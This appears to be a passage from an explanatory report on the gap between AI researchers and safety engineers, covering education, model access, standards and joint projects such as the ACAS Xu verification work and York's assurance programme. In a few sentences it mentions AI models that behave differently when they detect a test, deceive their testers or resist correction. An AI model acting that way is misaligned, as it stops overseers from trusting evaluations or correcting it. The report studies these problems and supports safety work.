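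Work on standards may count for even less. In late 2023, an international working group formed to write requirements for using AI in safety functions, which will affect cars, factories and chemical plants. A young researcher who joined it could influence several industries, but international standards don't list their authors, so the work wouldn't add to a publication record. Tenure committees probably undervalue such work, though nobody appears to have collected data on their decisions.

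### What each degree leaves out

Computer science students can usually graduate without carrying out a hazard analysis, and mechanical engineering students can often graduate without training a model. The National Academies committee wants computer science departments to teach systems and safety engineering. It also recommends graduate courses that combine machine learning with system safety, security and how people and machines work together. Regulators would need training too, to judge what developers tell them. Frueh quotes committee member Jonathan How as saying that companies could teach safety regulations to their current engineers.

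Engineers have also asked for changes to their own degrees. According to eCampus News, the NSF-funded Engineering Research Visioning Alliance brought together 28 engineering researchers and said in a report that every engineering undergraduate needs at least a basic course in AI. The alliance also wants each branch of engineering to develop its own AI courses for master's and doctoral students.

Both groups that made these recommendations know the fields well, but neither counted how many degrees already cover both subjects. The National Academies committee notes that courses on safe autonomy and trustworthy AI are starting to appear. Interviews by Rismani and colleagues give some indirect support to the committee's concern. The 30 practitioners they interviewed worked on the risks of machine learning but had no expertise in safety engineering.

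A basic AI course may also teach engineers to use a model to design a lighter bracket without teaching them how models fail. Askarpour and colleagues found that safety researchers already write more about machine learning as a tool than about the hazards of machines that contain it. A better exercise would have mixed teams of students write the safety case for a pedestrian detector, during which they would soon find that they mean different things by "validation".

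### Who can inspect the models?

An engineer analysing a machine normally receives its drawings and test records. Outsiders analysing a leading general-purpose model can often do little more than send it requests and read the answers. They can run a benchmark this way, but they can't use most verification tools, which need the model's parameters. They also can't check whether the benchmark's questions were in the training data, or see the developer's unpublished tests.

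Even as invited investigators, METR and Redwood Research couldn't run the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Data on physical systems can also be hard to get. For example, public reports of robotaxi crashes don't include the miles driven. The National Academies committee suggests that companies share more of the data, software and models behind safety-critical systems.

AI companies have reasons to withhold their models' parameters and training data. They can't take back published parameters if someone misuses them, and the training data may contain private information. Engineers can practise on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, but what they learn may not apply to a more capable closed model.

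Limited access affects university machine learning researchers as much as engineers. It helps explain why outsiders can't check developers' claims, but not why the two groups so rarely work together on models they can inspect. Access is much less of a problem inside the companies, and they could hire safety engineers immediately.

### Can standards keep up?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards about every five years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that AI models held the lead for a median of seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 37 times between reviews.

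This comparison overstates the problem. Most safety standards describe how to develop and check a product, so they don't have to change with every new model, just as ISO 26262 doesn't change with every new car. A manufacturer can also keep using an older model. If a hospital takes four months to test a model for summarising patients' notes, two newer and better models may be out by then, but the evidence for the one it tested is still valid.

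The slow pace of standards matters more when a new model brings a new kind of hazard. A standard written for chatbots that answer questions could leave out agents that run programs and send messages. The National Academies committee says standards and regulations change slowly, especially when countries have to agree on them. As interim measures, it suggests guidance documents and regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under a regulator's supervision.

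Frequent updates are also expensive. Most safety regulations already require manufacturers to control changes and retest the system afterwards, and the committee expects learned components to need additional rules. Changes can also be expensive when a regulator gets involved late. The FAA usually joins early in the development of an aircraft system, while the US road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. By then, a carmaker has already collected its training data, and starting again because a safety engineer has found a missing scenario would be costly.

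### Distrust on both sides

In 2026, a systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines described the distrust between the two communities. The engineer has written safety cases and attended accident site investigations, but also worries about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In conversations with AI organisations, the engineer met serious scepticism about whether system safety methods could add anything to computer science techniques.

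The engineer was just as critical of other safety professionals. Many of them assume that their existing methods will work for AI without much change, and many don't accept that advanced AI is a serious risk. In the engineer's view, AI safety researchers are right to reject the first assumption, but some also reject everything engineers know about assurance.

The engineer suggested three reasons why so few safety engineers are involved. Their methods may not scale to the problem, they may have explained those methods badly, or AI researchers may think of safety mainly as measuring what a model can do. Some evidence supports the first and third reasons. Researchers had to replace STPA's control diagram when they analysed a learned drone controller, and Silva found that almost all AI safety papers rely on automated metrics. But the engineer's account is one person's experience, and the claim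 that AI safety makes no meaningful use of these methods is too strong, because AI companies have begun to write safety documentation and researchers have tried STPA on AI agents.

*AI Safety for Everyone* argues that public discussion has come to treat AI safety as the prevention of existential catastrophe. This framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false picture of the field, and make people who doubt predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures in general.

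To show that the field is broader, its two authors searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations to and from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them. They then labelled the risks that each paper dealt with:

| Type of risk | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy or unusual data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring, including models nobody can interpret | 72 |
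| Wrong or incomplete requirements | 66 |
| Lack of control, including misaligned goals | 57 |
| Unsafe behaviour while learning | 54 |
| Deliberate attacks on the model | 49 |
| Changing conditions | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction | 20 |

Only a few of the 383 papers discussed existential risk directly. Most of the others dealt with problems that a reliability engineer would recognise, but only seven of the 383 mainly reported tests of real machines.

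The review's method partly explains this result. Its search terms included "robust", which brings in papers about noisy data. It left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. The review acknowledges these gaps. It also excluded papers about a single application, which probably removed many by engineers. The search is also out of date, because AI safety's share of conference papers has grown quickly since then.

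A count of topics can't show whether anyone feels excluded. It could even suggest the opposite, since hundreds of researchers published work on everyday safety problems. To test the claim, someone would have to ask safety engineers whether they had avoided the field, and why. An interest in extreme risks also doesn't always keep engineers out. For example, Open Philanthropy, which has funded a great deal of work on catastrophic AI risk, also paid for the National Academies study of physical systems.

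Researchers who study extreme risks could reply that such risks need dedicated work. Records of past incidents can't show how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is, and a method that makes a classifier more accurate on blurred photographs won't stop a model from deceiving its testers. Engineers also treat the worst accidents separately. HSE, for example, sets a special limit for large ones.

This is a good argument for funding research on existential risk, but not for defining the whole field by it. *AI Safety for Everyone* itself accepts that this research should continue. The two groups also need answers to many of the same questions, such as who can stop a deployment and how much evidence a developer needs before release. They can work on these questions together without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

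### Which obstacles could money or rules remove?

Funders could probably help the most for the least money. They could send joint proposals to reviewers from both fields, or stop sorting them into disciplinary panels, and then compare success rates before and after the change. They could also pay for the months that members of a new team need to learn each other's methods. Universities could count work on standards towards promotion and let students take courses in both departments. Joint programmes have already tried some of these measures.

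Access to models and test results depends more on law. A regulator could require developers to give qualified auditors confidential access to both. This wouldn't help every academic, but it would give safety engineers a reason to learn about large models and a way to use what they learned.

Rules can only partly solve the problem of how fast AI changes. A regulator can make a hospital or carmaker test each new version of an AI system before using it, but last year's list of hazards still won't cover an ability that nobody expected.

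Some of the distrust is also justified. Unlike the systems engineers usually work on, a large language model has no written specification and no short list of operating conditions, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. An engineer who ignores these differences will give bad advice, and researchers are right to question it. More money and better courses would help people understand the differences but wouldn't remove them.

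The differences are smaller for a learned component in a car or a factory robot. The machine has stated limits, engineers can add other safeguards, and both professions can see whether it hits anything. If computer scientists and engineers still rarely work together on these machines, the causes are more likely to be the ones that funders, universities and employers could change.

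## Where have they worked together, and what came of it?

The best-documented collaboration between the two fields began because aircraft computers were short of memory. Other joint work has come from a British research programme, US government funding, standards committees and a few university courses. Almost all of it concerns learned components in physical systems or hospitals, not general-purpose models.

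### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for computers certified for aircraft.

Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, aerospace researchers at Stanford, worked with others to train neural networks to imitate the table. They produced 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (5 options) and the time left before the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (9 values). Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The option with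 the lowest score is the best advice.

Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,300 adjustable numbers. Together they have about 600,000, which fit into 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

Earlier evaluations of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so the simulations could always miss bad advice that fell between two simulated cases. To address this, Julian and Kochenderfer joined three Stanford computer scientists, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can verify such networks. Earlier tools of this kind could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

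### How Reluplex works

Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (on) or zero if it is not (off). A network of 300 units therefore has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off units. Once the combination is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can solve these quickly, but there are too many combinations to try each one.

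Reluplex avoids most of them by letting units break their own rule for a while. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, x, and two hidden units. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the output is the sum of the two. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1:

1. Set every value to 0. The output is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
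2. The output has to equal the sum of the two units, so raise the first unit's output to 0.5. This breaks the unit's rule, because its input is still 0.
3. Raise that input to 0.5. This makes x equal to 0.5 as well.
4. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every rule holds, so the answer is yes, and x = 0.5 is an example.

The program found the answer without trying the units both on and off. In a larger network, it tries both states only for a unit it has already had to repair five times. After it settled about 10% of the units this way, the states of the rest often followed automatically.

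To prove a safety property, the user asks Reluplex to find an input that would violate it. If Reluplex shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

### What the team proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Some applied to most of the 45 networks and others to only one:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
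| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 for each property | Proved |
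| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The two refuted properties show why the team needed both kinds of expertise. Reluplex found inputs for which 35 networks ranked "clear of conflict" last, although the intruder was far away. The team concluded that this was acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. A computer scientist who didn't know this might have reported 35 dangerous faults. For the other property, in the last row of the table, the counterexample was a real disagreement between the network and the original lookup table. The team had already seen signs of it in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

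The proofs were slow, and one property took 50 hours to check on a single network. The program also used rounded arithmetic, so a result could in principle be wrong, although the team monitored the rounding error.

### What happened to the networks afterwards

The team published its program and experiments so that other researchers could use them. The networks became one of the field's most popular test cases, and the annual verification competition still includes them. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tests a different method on them. Others have extended Reluplex itself, most recently in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts it to convolutional networks, a type often used for images.

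However, each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, and a drone follows one piece of advice after another. A network could give reasonable advice every second and still steer the drone into a collision. Katz and colleagues recognised this and suggested that someone check whether following the advice avoids collisions.

Two researchers at other universities, Bak and Tran, did so five years later in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They started from every possible near-collision, meaning that the two aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart. They then worked backwards one second at a time to check whether the aircraft could have reached that point from a safe distance. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. This left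 about 1.3 million groups of near-collisions to trace back.

To make the problem as easy as possible for the networks, they assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and a drone that obeys instantly. They still found near-collisions in less than a minute, and these also happened with the original, unrounded networks. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the way of an intruder coming from behind, but the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder passed directly behind the drone, where the number for the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°.

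Random simulations would rarely have found these cases. When Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft were also climbing or descending relative to each other, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million simulations. So the networks could do as well as the table in ordinary simulations and still have serious faults.

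Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version was safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour). That is faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof covers few real flights. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision when the original networks were in use. They didn't analyse the table in the same way, so their work doesn't show that the networks were worse than the table.

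The collaboration has contributed far more to verification research than to aircraft, and the networks appear to have remained a prototype. But engineers have taken up the idea of combining them with other safeguards. In 2021, a French group that included Airbus engineers proposed pairing such networks with extracts from the table, which would take over wherever the networks couldn't be trusted, as a pressure mat can back up a camera.

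### The York programme

In 2018, the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, started the Assuring Autonomy International Programme with £12 million. York's safety specialists mostly work in its computer science department, which made it easier to find people who understood both fields.

The programme produced more guidance than software. The University of York highlights two early results. One is a study that divides the life of a learned model into stages, from collecting data to operation, and lists what developers should be able to show at each stage. The other is the Body of Knowledge, an online guide where developers can look up, for example, how to apply STPA to a robot that works alongside people. The programme also produced AMLAS, which Borg and colleagues in Sweden applied to their simulated braking system, so at least one of its products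 has been useful to outsiders.

The programme also paid part of the cost of the clearest proposal for dividing the work between the two professions. McDermid and Jia had noticed that both communities hold events on "AI safety" but that each event mostly attracts one side. They proposed a model with three layers, which they call an "AI sandwich":

| Layer | Who does most of the work | What they do |
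| --- | --- | --- |
| System safety | Safety engineers and experts in the application, such as doctors | Identify hazards, turn them into safety requirements and write the safety case |
| AI and machine learning safety | Machine learning specialists | Collect data, train the model and show that it meets the requirements |
| Safety-critical software engineering | Software safety specialists | Check the code for errors that could make the model behave unpredictably |

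Requirements go down from the first layer to the second, and evidence comes back up. If the evidence shows a problem, the two groups repeat the process.

One example is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Every few hours, it chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A sudden, large change in the vasopressor dose can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The system's first version recommended sudden dose changes for 35% of patients, compared with 2.6% for doctors.

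At the top layer, McDermid and Jia used medical knowledge to define the hazard as a change in dose of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next. They required the system to make such changes about as rarely as doctors do.

The researchers found that the model had no information about a patient's previous dose, so it couldn't detect whether a new dose was a big change. They added this information and penalized large changes during training. The share of patients with a sudden change in dose fell to 7.87%.

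For the bottom layer, they ran an automatic checker on the program's code and removed the errors it found. Such a checker can find a division by zero, for example, but it can't check whether the recommended dose is right.

The example is strong mainly because the safety engineers' question led directly to the machine learning fix. But 7.87% is still three times the doctors' rate. A penalty discourages large dose changes but doesn't prevent them, so a hospital would also want a limit on how much the dose can change in one step. The researchers measured the system's recommendations against records of past patients, which doesn't show that anyone would have recovered sooner.

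The same small group covered all three layers, so the example also doesn't show whether the model helps strangers work together. McDermid and Jia also point out that safety standards require stricter methods when a failure would be more dangerous, but nobody knows how to rank model training methods by strictness. The middle layer therefore has no equivalent of safety integrity levels.

### What US funders paid for

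At the start of this century, US government advisers called for research on cyber-physical systems, in which software monitors and controls a physical process, as in a power grid or an insulin pump. NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up programmes, as did agencies with practical problems to solve, including those responsible for transport, agriculture and health. The National Academies committee says these programmes had a "profound impact" in the US and abroad, and proposes a similar effort for AI in physical systems.

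This model is reasonable because agencies such as the Department of Transportation can supply real problems and may later use the results. But the committee gives no figures for the impact, and its chair, George Pappas, made his career partly in this field.

DARPA later funded the Assured Autonomy programme, which the National Academies committee says played a "pivotal role" in verifying systems with learned components. Boeing supplied one of the programme's test problems, a network that works out an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Because its input is an image, this network is much harder to verify than the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. Stanford researchers verified it together with a second network, which generates taxiway images from a few quantities, such as the aircraft's position. As with the collision-avoidance networks, aerospace engineers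 provided a specific system, and others developed new methods to check it.

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was the most direct attempt to fund AI safety research in US universities. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures. It aimed to find ways to design learned systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence", as NSF puts it. The programme covered both autonomous machines and generative AI, so it is one of the few in this section that included general-purpose models.

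NSF announced $10.9 million for the first round in 2023, which went to 11 projects, according to the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the programme. A second deadline followed in January 2024, but NSF has since archived the call, so researchers can no longer apply.

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists three divisions, all in the computing directorate. The engineering directorate didn't help run the programme, but engineers could apply, and one award went to Pappas and his colleague Nikolai Matni, who work on control at the University of Pennsylvania. It is too early to say whether the projects have changed how anyone builds machines.

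NSF also brought the two fields together in person, at a one-day workshop in Philadelphia in February 2025. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists the participants. The computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised the workshop, and the four discussion leaders included Corina Păsăreanu of NASA and Hadas Kress-Gazit, a professor of mechanical engineering at Cornell. Andreas Malikopoulos, who works in civil engineering at Cornell, also took part. Their participation suggests that "minimal interaction" is too strong a description of researchers who study robots and control, though the workshop lasted only one day.

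Germany has relied more on its car industry. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* describes several federally funded projects, led by the industry's association, on safety cases for automated driving. It argues that the problem needs close cooperation between companies and leading academics, which the government had no way to fund, and proposes a joint national research centre.

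### Joint standards

Standards committees are one of the few places where computer scientists and engineers have to agree on a text. Their standards can also go straight into use, because companies often have to follow one before they can sell a product.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, was the first general document on AI and functional safety. The international committee for AI standards wrote it with experts from the committee responsible for IEC 61508. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to the first. For the second, existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. For the third, nobody knows of such methods.

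TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements, and a certifier can't approve or reject a product based on it. A joint working group has been turning it into ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification with requirements.

The car industry moved faster, and in December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It adds to ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't see through fog. Simon Burton, who led the group that wrote ISO/PAS 8800, had earlier published research on the safety of autonomous systems with McDermid and Habli of York. Their collaboration is some evidence that academic work has influenced what carmakers have to do.

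In aviation, the US-based SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have run a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. Their standard, ARP6983/ED-324, has to fill the gap that the FAA's development assurance leaves for learned components. In early 2025, both this standard and TS 22440 were still drafts.

Road vehicles may have got a standard first because cars with learned components were already on public roads. Aviation regulators also have to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, so there is less reason to publish a standard early. Showing that a standard makes anything safer would require comparing products developed before and after its publication.

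### A bridge and a classroom

Civil engineers also have a shared test case, similar to the collision-avoidance networks. In the late 1990s, researchers monitored the Z24, a Swiss road bridge due for demolition, for most of a year. They then damaged it in stages and recorded how its vibrations changed. Their data became a standard test for methods that try to detect damage automatically.

The Z24 bridge is a good example of distribution shift. When the temperature dropped below freezing, the asphalt stiffened and the bridge's natural frequencies rose. Weather alone changed some of them by more than 10%. A novelty detector trained only on data from warm days would raise an alarm on the first cold night, even though the bridge was undamaged. Engineers who knew about the asphalt could explain the false alarm and add temperature to the model's inputs. Much of the later work came from civil and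 mechanical engineers who learned the statistical methods themselves, so the bridge is a better example of the two fields sharing data than of them working together.

Stanford's aeronautics and computer science departments both list a course called Validation of Safety Critical Systems, which teaches parts of both fields. Kochenderfer, who helped create the collision-avoidance networks, co-wrote its textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*. Students learn to search for failures, estimate how likely they are, prove that a system can't reach a dangerous state, and monitor it while it runs. Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the examples.

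The course is mainly about algorithms. It would prepare an engineer to check a learned controller, but it would give a computer scientist little practice in running a hazard analysis with doctors or factory workers. It also shows that a research collaboration can lead to teaching, which may affect more people than the original papers.

### What the successful projects have in common

A narrow task, a test object that anyone could use, and years of funding might explain why some of these projects had more influence than others.

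| Project | Narrow task? | Shared test object? | Long funding? | Use by outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision-avoidance networks and Reluplex | Yes | Yes | For the aircraft system, but not clearly for the verifier | Wide use in research |
| York programme | No | No single one | Yes | Guidance applied elsewhere |
| Sepsis example | Yes | Public hospital records | Part of the York programme | None known |
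| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | No | No | Two rounds | Too early to tell |
| Z24 bridge | Yes | Yes | No | Wide use in research |

The two projects with the widest research use both had a narrow task and a shared test object. This probably helped because a computer scientist can download the 45 networks and test a new method without knowing how to fly a drone, and anyone can compare the results with earlier ones. The engineers have already done the difficult work of deciding what counts as dangerous.

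A narrow task isn't enough by itself. The sepsis example had one clear hazard and used public records, but others don't seem to have adopted it as a test. Long-term funding matters more for work that is never finished, such as guidance and standards. The Stanford team could write Reluplex with partial support from Intel, but only because others had spent years developing the aircraft system.

Working in the same place may matter as much as any of these features. Five Stanford researchers wrote the Reluplex paper, and York's specialists shared a department. They could ask each other what a word meant without first writing a joint proposal.

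Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. The cases are also well known because they produced something, whereas a failed collaboration usually leaves no paper. If many failed projects also had a narrow task and a shared test object, these features wouldn't explain success. A funder could check this by reviewing all the joint projects it has supported, including those that produced nothing, and recording whether each had both features before looking at its results.

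A shared test case can also draw attention away from the problem it came from. For five years, researchers mostly competed to find faster ways to prove properties of single pieces of the networks' advice, while the networks still had faults that could steer a drone into another aircraft. Bak and Tran found these faults by returning to the original engineering question of whether the aircraft would collide.
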